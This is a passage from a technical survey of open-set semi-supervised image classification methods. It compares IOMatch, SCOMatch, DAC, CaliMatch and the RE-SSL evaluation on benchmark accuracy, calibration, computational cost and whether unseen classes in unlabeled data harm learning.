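Another test of the methods used images from all ten classes, with the four unseen classes merged into a single "unknown" class. OpenMatch's balanced accuracy over the resulting seven classes was 14.4%. A model that labels every image "unknown" would get one class in seven right, or 14.3%, so OpenMatch was rejecting almost everything. Wrongly rejected images tend to stay rejected, because FixMatch never trains on them.

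On CIFAR-100, with 50 seen classes and four labels per class, FixMatch reached 45.6% accuracy without unseen classes in the unlabeled data and 43.9% with them. OpenMatch reached 37.6% with them. The outliers lowered FixMatch's accuracy by 1.7 points, and filtering them with OpenMatch lowered accuracy by another 6.3. Li and colleagues concluded that "a bad detector is worse than no detector at all".

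### IOMatch: training on the outliers

IOMatch keeps the classifier and the detectors but does not throw away the images it suspects of being outliers. It combines the two sets of predictions into probabilities for K + 1 classes, where K is the number of seen classes and the extra class means "unknown". With pₖ as the classifier's probability for class k, the combined probabilities are

qₖ = pₖ · dₖ for each seen class, and q_unknown = Σₖ pₖ(1 − dₖ)

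For the truck, suppose the classifier gives probabilities of 0.01 for cat, 0.01 for dog and 0.98 for horse, and the detectors give 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. "Horse" then gets 0.98 × 0.30, or about 0.29, "unknown" gets 0.70, and "cat" and "dog" get almost nothing.

IOMatch trains a third output layer, the open-set classifier, to reproduce the combined probabilities on a heavily distorted copy of the image, provided the largest is above 0.5. It trains the ordinary classifier on the image only if that classifier's confidence is above 0.95 and the "unknown" probability is below 0.5. IOMatch therefore uses the truck image to train only the open-set classifier.

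A wrongly rejected horse still contributes to training. If the detector gives the horse seen from behind a probability of 0.4, its target is about 0.39 for "horse" and 0.61 for "unknown". This target is partly right and can improve as the detectors do. But it is also the kind of wrong target that Chen and colleagues warn about, because it teaches the open-set classifier that the horse is more likely to be something else.

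In the tests so far, the benefit has outweighed this drawback. With four labels per class, IOMatch reached 89.7% on the six animal classes, 8 points above FixMatch. On CIFAR-100 with 50 seen classes, its accuracy was almost the same whether the unlabeled data included images from unseen classes (56.1%) or not (55.9%). With 25 labels per class, its lead over FixMatch shrank to about one point on both tasks. Li and colleagues did not run a labeled-only baseline.

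### SCOMatch: a memory of likely outliers

In IOMatch, the "unknown" class still depends on detectors that learn from a few labels. *SCOMatch* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead collects examples of outliers and trains on them as if they were labeled. It uses a single classifier with K + 1 outputs and no separate detectors.

At each training step, SCOMatch adds to a queue the image in the unlabeled batch whose highest seen-class probability is lowest. The queue holds eight images per seen class, or 48 for the six animals, and the oldest drops out when a new one enters. A horse added by mistake therefore leaves after 48 steps unless SCOMatch selects it again. Each step trains the model on the labeled images and an equal number of images drawn from the queue, which are labeled "unknown". The model then pseudo-labels the unlabeled images using all K + 1 classes.

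Wang and colleagues report that the queue contained many mistakes early in training but improved quickly. That improvement depends on the unlabeled data containing outliers. If the data contained only animals, SCOMatch would still add the animal with the lowest confidence score to the queue at every step and train the network to classify it as unknown.

The table gives accuracy on the seen classes in their tests.

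| Dataset (seen / unseen classes) | Labels per class | FixMatch | OpenMatch | IOMatch | SCOMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 25 | 91.9% | 54.9% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 50 | 91.3% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (55 / 45) | 25 | 69.9% | 67.1% | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (80 / 20) | 25 | 63.6% | 52.1% | 63.7% | 64.4% |

OpenMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 54.9% to 91.3% when the number of labels doubled, which suggests that its detectors need a minimum number of labels to work. SCOMatch was more accurate than FixMatch in every row, but by less than 3 points. Again, there was no labeled-only baseline.

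The results in the two papers conflict on how much the tasks should share. Li and colleagues put IOMatch's detectors behind an extra layer that gives them their own features, and removing that layer lowered the score by up to 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues found that two separate output layers on the same encoder interfered with each other. On CIFAR-10, SCOMatch reached 90.5% with two output layers, below FixMatch's 91.7% in the same test, and 94.4% with a single output layer.

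### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Diversify and Conquer* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposed a detector that depends less on the labels. The method, DAC, trains ten classifiers on a shared encoder and rewards them for making statistically independent predictions on unlabeled images. The labels train the classifiers to agree on most horses, but no label determines their predictions for a truck, so one may predict "horse" and another "deer". DAC treats images with low agreement as likely outliers.

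DAC reduces the weight of such images instead of removing them. An image with an agreement score s below the cutoff τ gets the weight (s/τ)^1.5, so an image at half the cutoff gets a weight of about 0.35. Kong and colleagues observed that rejecting too many images did more harm than keeping some outliers.

Their comparison includes a labeled-only baseline. The table gives accuracy on the seen classes, with 13 and 65 labels per class on ImageNet-30.

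| Dataset (seen / unseen classes) | Labels per class | Labeled only | FixMatch | OpenMatch | IOMatch | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 5 | 26.8% | 85.6% | 47.3% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 25 | 34.5% | 92.4% | 61.8% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (50 / 50) | 5 | 23.5% | 50.4% | 52.4% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (50 / 50) | 25 | 45.1% | 69.9% | 68.0% | 69.9% | 71.1% |
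| ImageNet-30 (20 / 10) | 13 | 30.1% | 72.7% | 55.8% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| ImageNet-30 (20 / 10) | 65 | 55.8% | 87.7% | 63.5% | 91.3% | 92.1% |

Every method in the table beat the baseline, including FixMatch, which has no protection against unseen classes. The baseline is easy to beat with so few labels, and most of the gain comes from simply using the unlabeled data. Kong and colleagues left out UASD and DS3L because both did worse than a labeled-only model in this setting.

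GGR, the gradient correction described in the previous section, can be added to any of these methods. With five labels per class on CIFAR-10, it raised IOMatch's accuracy from 89.9% to 91.9%, its largest gain, but OpenMatch's only from 47.3% to 47.4%. GGR cannot bring back images that OpenMatch has already rejected. It increased DAC's training time by about 11%. In the same tests, UAGreg, a 2024 method that smooths its outlier estimates over a graph of similar images, had the highest accuracy in all six CIFAR-100 settings. UAGreg trailed DAC in all six in Kong and colleagues' tests, so the ranking of the best methods depends on who runs the comparison.

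Other methods make use of outliers instead of excluding them. *SSB* keeps confident pseudo-labels even on likely outliers, on the view that a truck that looks like a horse can act as a distorted picture of one. *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision* (Wallin, Svensson and colleagues, 2023) trains on all the unlabeled images using tasks that need no class labels. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) uses a tree of categories, so that an unfamiliar species of beetle can still be classified as a beetle. With 20 labels per class on iNaturalist19, a dataset of plant and animal species, this method matched a model trained on fully labeled data.

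*Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) points out that OpenMatch, IOMatch and SCOMatch assume the classes are about equally common, and that they perform poorly when the unlabeled data are imbalanced.

### Costs

No theorem guarantees that any of these methods will do at least as well as the labeled-only baseline, and OpenMatch did worse in a controlled test covered in a later section. The filter also depends on how closely the heads' probabilities match actual frequencies, and *CaliMatch* tries to improve that match.

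The extra layers are small. IOMatch has about 3% more parameters than FixMatch. The additional losses add more computation than the layers do, because they require more copies of each image. A FixMatch step with 64 labeled and 128 unlabeled images processes 320 copies. OpenMatch also processes two more crops of 128 unlabeled images for its detectors, which brings the total to 576 if its batch of accepted images is also 128. It also sorts the whole unlabeled set once per epoch.

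| Method | Added to the classifier | Warm-up before unlabeled images train the classifier | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCF | One outlier score | 100 epochs | Automatic cutoff |
| OpenMatch | One detector per class | 10 epochs | Three loss weights and a cutoff |
| IOMatch | Detectors, a feature layer and an open-set classifier | None | Three loss weights and two thresholds |
| SCOMatch | One extra class and a queue | None | Queue length and images added per step |
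| DAC | Ten classifiers, a feature layer and a memory of past images | A short period | Three loss weights, an automatic cutoff and the strength of the down-weighting |

Choosing these settings also requires labels. Saito and colleagues tuned OpenMatch on 50 held-out labels per class for the CIFAR datasets, as many as they used for training in their smallest experiments. The held-out images contained no outliers, so they could use them to measure accuracy on the seen classes but not how many outliers the detectors missed.

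## CaliMatch: correcting overconfident filters

OpenMatch and its successors filter unlabeled images by comparing probabilities with fixed thresholds. A threshold of 0.95 limits errors to at most 5% of the accepted pseudo-labels only if the network is right as often as its confidence implies. *CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-100, fewer than 65% of FixMatch's predictions were correct when it was more than 90% confident. Even late in training, more than 13% of the unlabeled images had wrong pseudo-labels, although every image belonged to one of the labeled classes.

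Rahman and colleagues trace the overconfidence to ordinary cross-entropy training, which rewards a probability of 1 for the labeled class even if the image is ambiguous. In *CaliMatch*, Bae, Kim and Do try to correct it during training by calibrating both OpenMatch's classifier and its detector for each seen class, since a safe method relies on the confidence of both.

### Expected calibration error

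The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N the total. The next table shows an example with 100 predictions and three bins. (Bae and colleagues used 15.)

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
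|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.70 | 20 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.95 | 50 | 0.97 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.125. A threshold of 0.95 accepts the 50 predictions in the last row. Their confidence implies one or two mistakes, but there are ten.

The problem is worst when labels are scarce, which is when people most need unlabeled data. On CIFAR-100, Rahman and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.157 for FixMatch with 100 labels per class, 0.212 with 25 and 0.359 with 4.

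A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. If six classes are equally common, a model that always gives each a probability of one sixth has an ECE of zero but is right only one time in six.

### Targets taken from validation accuracy

Label smoothing is a standard remedy for overconfidence. It lowers the target for the correct class, for example from 1 to 0.9, and divides the rest among the other classes. But a fixed amount of smoothing can overcorrect. Rahman and colleagues added label smoothing to SoftMatch, a relative of FixMatch that weights pseudo-labels by confidence. With 25 labels per class, the ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.079 on CIFAR-100 but rose from 0.030 to 0.068 on CIFAR-10, where the model was already well calibrated.

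CaliMatch sets the amount of smoothing from the model's measured accuracy:

1. During a short warm-up, it trains the classifier and the detectors on the labeled images and applies OpenMatch's soft consistency loss to the unlabeled ones.
2. After every epoch, it sorts a set of labeled validation images into 30 bins by the classifier's confidence and computes the accuracy in each bin.
3. For each labeled training image, it finds the bin that matches the classifier's current confidence. That bin's accuracy becomes the target for the correct class, and the other classes share the remainder equally.
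4. After the warm-up, it adds a loss that pulls the classifier's probabilities toward these targets.

Suppose the seen classes are cat, dog and horse, and the classifier gives a labeled horse a confidence of 0.97. If it correctly classifies 80% of validation images with similar confidence, the targets are 0.80 for "horse" and 0.10 each for "cat" and "dog". The detectors have their own bins and targets. If the reference accuracy is 0.90, the target is 0.90 for the horse detector and 0.10 for each of the other two.

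The calibration loss uses the network's scores divided by a temperature T, which starts at 1.5 and which training adjusts along with the weights. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together but never changes which class comes first. This lets both losses use the same scores. The ordinary classification loss still rewards confidence near 1 at a temperature of 1, while the calibration loss acts on the scaled probabilities. The detectors have a separate temperature.

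People usually apply temperature scaling as a correction after training. Bae and colleagues argue that this is too late in semi-supervised learning, because the overconfident pseudo-labels will already have affected the weights.

These targets apply only to labeled images, all of which belong to seen classes. Trucks have no confidence target, so any improvement on them has to carry over from training on the animals.

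### The combined score

CaliMatch estimates the probability that an unlabeled image belongs to any seen class by combining the calibrated outputs:

s = Σₖ pₖ · qₖ

where pₖ is the classifier's probability for class k and qₖ is the probability from that class's detector. FixMatch trains on the image only if s is above 0.5 and the largest pₖ is above 0.95.

Consider a truck with classifier scores of 4.6 for "horse" and 0 for "cat" and "dog". At a temperature of 1.5, "horse" gets a probability of 0.915 and the other two get 0.043 each. If the calibrated detectors give 0.60 for horse, 0.10 for dog and 0.05 for cat, the combined score is

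0.915 × 0.60 + 0.043 × 0.10 + 0.043 × 0.05 ≈ 0.56

The truck passes the test for seen classes but fails the confidence test, because its confidence of 0.915 is below the threshold of 0.95. With the same detector values but no temperature, its confidence would be 0.98 and its score 0.59, and FixMatch would train on it labeled as a horse.

The score equals one minus IOMatch's "unknown" probability, and IOMatch applies the same two cutoffs before it trains its ordinary classifier. CaliMatch's filter therefore differs from IOMatch's only in the probabilities it uses.

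### Accuracy in eight settings

Bae and colleagues tested CaliMatch on four datasets at mismatch ratios of 30% and 60%, with five runs each. SVHN had 50 labels for each of six seen digits, and CIFAR-10 had 400 for each of six seen animals. CIFAR-100 had 100 labels for each of 50 seen classes, and TinyImageNet had 100 for each of 100 seen classes. The table gives percent accuracy on the seen classes. ADELLO is a calibration-based method designed for unequal class sizes.

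| Method | SVHN 30% | SVHN 60% | CIFAR-10 30% | CIFAR-10 60% | CIFAR-100 30% | CIFAR-100 60% | TinyImageNet 30% | TinyImageNet 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled only | 85.8 | 85.8 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 60.2 | 60.2 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| MTCF | 89.3 | 86.8 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 66.9 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 41.0 |
| Safe-Student | 90.9 | 90.3 | 81.9 | 80.6 | 64.4 | 62.7 | 42.4 | 40.8 |
| FixMatch | 95.3 | 94.2 | 88.1 | 85.5 | 68.7 | 64.7 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
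| ADELLO | 95.7 | 94.3 | 88.8 | 86.7 | 69.0 | 65.2 | 44.7 | 42.8 |
| IOMatch | 95.7 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 69.4 | 65.6 | 46.3 | 43.2 |
| SCOMatch | 95.8 | 94.6 | 90.3 | 86.8 | 66.3 | 63.8 | 44.1 | 42.1 |
| OpenMatch | 96.6 | 95.7 | 88.0 | 86.2 | 69.7 | 65.7 | 46.9 | 44.0 |
| CaliMatch | 96.8 | 96.6 | 90.3 | 87.6 | 72.3 | 68.6 | 47.5 | 44.7 |

CaliMatch had the highest accuracy in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, CIFAR-10 at 30%, it trailed SCOMatch by 0.05 points. Its lead over OpenMatch ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points.

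Plain FixMatch beat the labeled-only baseline in all eight settings, by 3.2 to 11.2 points. It also beat MTCF and Safe-Student in every setting, though both were designed to handle unseen classes. This may be partly because MTCF uses MixMatch, which is older than FixMatch, and its training on CIFAR-10 broke down at around epoch 80. Safe-Student's results may also be lower because Bae and colleagues found no official code and wrote their own version. Most of CaliMatch's gain over the baseline came from FixMatch's ordinary use of unlabeled data, to which CaliMatch added 1.4 to 3.9 points.

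Every method was less accurate at 60% mismatch than at 30%, but the unlabeled sets again had a fixed size, so the unseen classes may not account for the whole drop. These rankings conflict with other benchmark results, which the next section covers.

On ImageNet, Bae and colleagues used 500 seen classes with 150 labels each and 500,000 unlabeled images, 60% of them from unseen classes. CaliMatch reached 63.0%, compared with 61.8% for OpenMatch and 56.7% for the baseline. They lowered the confidence threshold for CaliMatch and OpenMatch from 0.95 to 0.7 and did not run FixMatch.

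### What each calibration contributed

Bae and colleagues removed one or both corrections at 60% mismatch to separate their effects. Without either correction, CaliMatch differs from OpenMatch only in the combined score. The left half of the table gives classification accuracy in percent, and the right half gives the ECE for detecting unseen classes (lower is better).

| Calibrated part | Accuracy: SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Detection ECE: SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
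|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (OpenMatch) | 95.7 | 86.2 | 65.7 | 44.0 | 0.105 | 0.126 | 0.338 | 0.396 |
| Detectors only | 96.1 | 86.5 | 66.2 | 43.7 | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.149 | 0.189 |
| Classifier only | 96.2 | 87.6 | 67.0 | 44.7 | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.320 | 0.366 |
| Both | 96.6 | 87.6 | 68.6 | 44.7 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.238 |

Calibrating the classifier raised accuracy more than calibrating the detectors did on every dataset, but calibrating the detectors did more to make the detection scores reliable. On CIFAR-100, calibrating only the detectors raised accuracy by 0.5 points, calibrating only the classifier raised it by 1.3, and calibrating both raised it by 2.9. Bae and colleagues suggest that the classifier also benefits from the detectors' smoothed targets because the classifier and detectors share an encoder.

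Better calibrated detection scores did not always lead to better decisions. The F1 score for unseen classes combines the share of flagged images that are outliers with the share of outliers that are flagged. With both calibrations, it rose from 0.858 to 0.889 on SVHN but changed by less than 0.01 on the other three datasets. One possible reason is that a temperature moves a detector's probability toward 0.5, which is also the cutoff, but not past it.

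Better classifier calibration does not guarantee higher accuracy either. On TinyImageNet at 60% mismatch, MTCF had a lower classification ECE than CaliMatch (0.133 against 0.233), but its accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

Simpler calibration methods achieved part of CaliMatch's gain. On CIFAR-10 at 60% mismatch, fixed label smoothing of the classifier raised OpenMatch's accuracy from 86.2% to 86.8%. RankMixup, which trains the classifier to be less confident on blended images, raised it to 87.1%, and CaliMatch reached 87.6%. Fixed smoothing of both the classifier and the detectors made training unstable and lowered accuracy to 83.5%. Bae and colleagues take this as evidence that the detectors need a learned temperature.

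The choice of thresholds does not explain CaliMatch's lead over OpenMatch. Across twelve combinations of seen-class cutoff (0.5 to 0.8) and confidence threshold (0.93 to 0.97) on the same task, CaliMatch's accuracy stayed between 87.2% and 88.1%, and OpenMatch's between 85.5% and 86.6%.

### Other networks, heart recordings and fewer labels

Bae and colleagues used a network called Wide ResNet 28-2 for all the CaliMatch comparisons above except the one on ImageNet. When they switched to DenseNet-121 without retuning, OpenMatch reached 71.6% on CIFAR-10 at 60% mismatch, below the labeled-only baseline's 75.2%, while CaliMatch reached 80.8%. A method can therefore be safe with one network and harmful with another on the same data.

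*SafeECGMatch* (Koh and Jang, 2026) tested CaliMatch on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. It used PTB-XL, a public collection, with 50 labels for each of three seen diagnostic groups. The baseline's accuracy was 73.4%. At 30% mismatch, CaliMatch led OpenMatch by 1.4 points. At 60%, calibration cut the ECE from 0.155 to 0.054 but hardly improved accuracy, which was 83.0% for OpenMatch and 83.1% for CaliMatch. A doctor reading the output might still value the better calibrated confidence.

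CaliMatch can fail badly with very few labels. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* tested it using unlabeled data with unknown classes and unequal class sizes. On SVHN with ten labels per class, CaliMatch averaged 55.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, compared with 84.9% for OpenMatch and 89.7% for FixMatch. With 25 labels per class, CaliMatch reached 90.7%. Since OpenMatch did much better on the same data with ten labels per class, the calibration itself may have caused the failure.

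### Costs in computation and labels

The supplement to *CaliMatch* reports how much computation one training step on CIFAR-10 takes, in billions of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

| Method | Billions of operations per step | Relative to labeled only |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled only | 42.9 | 1.0 |
| FixMatch | 64.3 | 1.5 |
| Safe-Student | 64.3 | 1.5 |
| IOMatch | 64.4 | 1.5 |
| OpenMatch | 85.8 | 2.0 |
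| CaliMatch | 85.8 | 2.0 |
| ADELLO | 128.6 | 3.0 |
| MTCF | 150.1 | 3.5 |
| SCOMatch | 214.4 | 5.0 |

The computation per step is almost exactly proportional to the number of image copies that pass through the network, at about 0.43 billion operations per copy. The baseline processes 100 labeled images per step. FixMatch processes 50 labeled images and two copies each of 50 unlabeled ones, and OpenMatch and CaliMatch add a third copy for the consistency loss. Calibration adds almost no computation. The figures cover a single step, so they leave out the 100,000 steps that Safe-Student's teacher trained beforehand.

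CaliMatch's larger drawback is its need for validation labels. Other methods use them to choose settings, but CaliMatch also needs them after every epoch to compute its targets. Bae and colleagues set aside 10% of the training dataset for validation. If that means the original dataset, there were more than 4,000 validation labels for SVHN's six seen digits, compared with 300 training labels, and the results don't show whether CaliMatch would beat a baseline trained on both sets. If it means 10% of the labeled images, SVHN had 30 validation images for 30 bins, far too few to measure the accuracy in each bin. Even with 100 images in a bin, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points.

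### The theoretical argument

Bae and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why calibration should help. Let ε be the probability that an accepted image has a wrong pseudo-label or comes from an unseen class, and let η be the calibration error. They derive the bound

ε ≤ 1 − min(τ₁, τ₂) + η

where τ₁ is the cutoff for the seen-class score and τ₂ the confidence threshold. They then compare two gradients. One comes from the accepted images with their pseudo-labels, and the other from the accepted seen-class images with their true labels. The difference between them is at most a constant times ε times the number of accepted images, so better calibration brings training closer to the ideal.

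At the default cutoff of 0.5, the bound on ε is at least 0.5 even if calibration is perfect, so half of the accepted images could still be harmful. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would require both thresholds to be 0.95 and η to be zero. The argument also depends on the probabilities being calibrated on the unlabeled data, including the trucks, but CaliMatch calibrates them on labeled images of seen classes.

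Neither result involves the labeled-only baseline. A gradient close to the ideal one suggests that the unlabeled images will help, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will do at least as well on new images as one trained on the labeled images alone.

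## RE-SSL: testing whether unseen classes cause the harm

Many experiments on unseen classes, including CaliMatch's, keep the size of the unlabeled set fixed, so each added image of an unseen class replaces one of a seen class. He et al. argue that such experiments cannot show which change lowers accuracy. Their evaluation, RE-SSL, keeps the seen-class images constant and varies only the unseen-class images.

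### Two changes at once

Suppose a researcher always uses 20,000 unlabeled images. At a mismatch ratio of 0%, all of them show seen classes. At 60%, 12,000 of them are replaced with images of unseen classes, leaving 8,000 that show seen classes. If accuracy falls, the cause may be that the new images misled the classifier, or that it had 12,000 fewer useful images to learn from. A safe method can only help with the first problem, because even a perfect filter would leave the classifier with only 8,000 useful images.

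The 37-point drop that Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues reported for FixMatch is an extreme case. Their comparison replaced all 46,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images with TinyImageNet ones, so it doesn't show how much of the drop the new images caused.

For their main test, He and colleagues used the first five classes of CIFAR-10 (airplane, car, bird, cat and deer) as seen classes and the other five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) as unseen ones. Each half has 25,000 training images. They drew 100 labeled images at random from the seen half, about 20 per class, and added a fixed number of unlabeled images from the same half (5,000 in the paper's code, published on GitHub by rundohe as *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on SSL Model*). They then added between 0 and 25,000 unseen-class images.

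| Design | Seen-class images | Unseen-class images | Mismatch ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | 20,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed total | 8,000 | 12,000 | 60% |
| RE-SSL | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| RE-SSL | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| RE-SSL | 5,000 | 25,000 | 83% |

In RE-SSL, the difference between the first condition and any later one is what a perfect filter would gain.

He and colleagues tested ten ordinary semi-supervised methods and five designed to cope with unseen classes. They ran each method three times and measured accuracy on seen classes only. They did not include DS3L or Safe-Student.

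### Two measures of robustness

Let r be the number of unseen-class images divided by 25,000, and Acc(r) the accuracy at that point. RE-SSL measures r at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is the value of a in the straight line a·r + b that best fits the seven accuracies. The worst adjacent change is the steepest fall between neighboring points:

min over i of [Acc(rᵢ₊₁) − Acc(rᵢ)] / (rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ)

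For example, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 36.5% between r = 0.8 and r = 1. This drop of 7.7 points over a 0.2 increase in r gives a worst adjacent change of −38.5 points per unit of r.

Neither measure compares a method with the labeled-only baseline. A method that ignored its unlabeled data would get a perfect slope of zero, and one with a steep slope could still beat the baseline throughout. The worst adjacent change is also sensitive to noise, because it divides by the gap between points. CAFA, one of the five methods designed for unseen classes, has a worst change of −12.0, but this comes from a dip of 1.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

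### CIFAR-10 with 100 labels

The table gives accuracy for different numbers of unseen-class images, followed by the two measures in percentage points per unit of r. FlexMatch and FreeMatch are variants of FixMatch that adjust the confidence threshold during training.

| Method | 0 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | Slope | Worst adjacent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled only | 61.7% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 0 | 0 |
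| Pseudo-labels | 67.7% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 65.4% | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 54.7% | 50.5% | 36.5% | −22.3 | −38.5 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% | 71.7% | 70.4% | 63.8% | −10.7 | −26.5 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 72.3% | 60.8% | 44.0% | −28.7 | −82.5 |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 60.6% | 57.9% | 47.3% | −21.1 | −53.5 |
| MTCF | 77.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 69.2% | −7.0 | −14.5 |
| UASD | 61.8% | 61.9% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 0.0 | −1.0 |
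| CAFA | 65.2% | 65.2% | 64.1% | 64.0% | −1.3 | −12.0 |
| Fix-A-Step | 66.2% | 63.4% | 55.5% | 50.9% | −13.8 | −38.0 |

OpenMatch has an outlier detector for each seen class, yet its accuracy fell below the baseline with the first 5,000 unseen-class images. MTCF, which has a single outlier score, lost 8 points over the full range but still ended 7.5 points above the baseline. MTCF was more accurate than UASD at every point, although it looks worse when the two are compared by slope alone.

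UASD's accuracy is stable and matches the baseline's because the unlabeled data hardly affected it. In a second experiment, He and colleagues kept the number of unseen-class images constant and varied the number of seen-class images from 0 to 25,000. UASD's accuracy stayed between 61.7% and 62.0%, so it gained nothing from the useful images. He and colleagues instead attribute this stability to UASD's comparison of current and past predictions.

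The second experiment also shows how much the confound can matter. The number of unseen-class images was apparently 5,000, since the results with 5,000 images of each kind almost exactly match those of the main test. The rows of the next table show the results with 5,000 seen-class images, then with 5,000 unseen-class images added, and then with only the unseen-class images.

| Method | Effect of adding the unseen classes | Effect of then removing the seen classes |
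|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | −6.5 points | −12.9 points |
| MTCF | −2.9 points | −5.5 points |
| OpenMatch | −10.7 points | −5.0 points |
| UASD | +0.1 points | −0.1 points |

For FixMatch and MTCF, about two thirds of the total loss came from removing useful images. For OpenMatch, about two thirds came from adding the unseen classes.

### CIFAR-100 with 1,000 labels

On CIFAR-100, with 50 seen classes and 1,000 labels, the baseline's accuracy was 42.2%.

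| Method | No unseen classes | All unseen-class images |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 44.1% | 17.6% |
| OpenMatch | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| MTCF | 24.8% | 22.2% |
| UASD | 41.5% | 41.1% |
| CAFA | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| Fix-A-Step | 44.8% | 24.1% |
| UDA | 38.0% | 39.6% |

OpenMatch and MTCF were below the baseline before any unseen class appeared, so unseen classes cannot be the cause. The more likely cause is the detectors, which had about 20 labels per class to learn from. Li and colleagues had already found that an unreliable detector can do more harm than outliers when labels are extremely scarce.

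He and colleagues suggest calling a method robust if its slope is at least −0.02, or −2 points per unit of r. MTCF meets this standard on CIFAR-100, with a slope of −1.8 points, even though it was at least 17 points below the baseline throughout. All 14 methods tested on CIFAR-100 were below the baseline when all the unseen-class images were added.

### Number, choice, nearness and balance of unseen classes

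He and colleagues then changed what the unseen-class images showed. In the first three of these tests on CIFAR-10, they kept the number of such images at 5,000.

They first drew the images from one to five classes. Most methods did better with more classes, possibly because a single class forms a large, uniform group that a classifier can easily mistake for one of the classes it knows. VAT, for example, rose from 60.6% with one class to 67.7% with five. FixMatch instead fell from 71.0% with one class to 44.1% with four, then rose to 54.7% with five.

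The choice of class also mattered. The table shows accuracy when all 5,000 images came from one class.

| Method | None | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 53.3% | 52.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% | 63.6% | 54.6% | 64.8% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| MTCF | 77.2% | 70.3% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 68.9% | 72.3% |

Unlabeled trucks raised FixMatch's accuracy by almost 10 points. Cars were a seen class, so the network may have learned something useful about wheels and windshields from trucks pseudo-labeled "car". The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and dogs helped much less even though cats were also a seen class. The paper's tables of standard deviations leave out FixMatch, so it's hard to judge how much of the gain was due to chance.

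To test the effect of nearness, He and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 images with handwritten digits from MNIST. Most methods did worse with the digits, even though digits look nothing like animals or vehicles. MTCF's accuracy was between 57.3% and 63.2%, depending on the digit, and VAT's fell from 71.0% to between 56.4% and 58.1%. Batch normalization may contribute to the harm, as Zhao and colleagues found when they mixed pictures of clothing with digits.

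FixMatch and Fix-A-Step were the exceptions. With digits, FixMatch reached 68.9% to 70.4%, compared with 61.2% without unseen classes. Fix-A-Step rose from 66.2% to as much as 69.3%, but its results without unseen classes had a standard deviation of 8 points between runs.

Of the factors tested, the balance among unseen classes mattered least. Making some unseen classes much more common than others changed most methods' accuracy by less than two percentage points, though FixMatch's accuracy ranged from 52.9% to 60.3%.

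The results on other kinds of data are mixed. On Letter, a tabular dataset of measurements of printed letters, MTCF's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 51.2%. On Forest, also tabular, FixMatch rose from 57.7% to 58.6%. On a collection of news articles, FixMatch varied between 76.5% and 90.3% with no clear trend. The reported results for these datasets include no labeled-only baseline, so they can't show whether a method was safe.

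### Harm is common but not inevitable

The paper concludes that unseen classes do not necessarily harm semi-supervised learning and can sometimes improve it. Its conference slides are more emphatic: "Unseen Classes Do NOT Always Hurt SSL Performance!" A few clear cases where unseen classes do no harm are enough to support that claim, and the best candidates are FixMatch's results with trucks and digits.

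In the main tables, however, accuracy was lower with all the unseen-class images added than with none for 13 of 15 methods on CIFAR-10 and 13 of 14 on CIFAR-100. He and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy fell for the vast majority of methods. The number of seen-class images did not change, so a shortage of them cannot explain the decline. RE-SSL therefore gives stronger evidence that unseen classes cause harm than the experiments it criticizes do.

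The conditions may still differ in how often the network sees each image. If the number of training steps is fixed, adding images makes each one appear less often. With 5,000 seen-class and 25,000 unseen-class images, only one in six images in a typical unlabeled batch shows a seen class. Some of the decline could then come from less training on useful images instead of from wrong pseudo-labels, and longer training might reverse that part of the decline.

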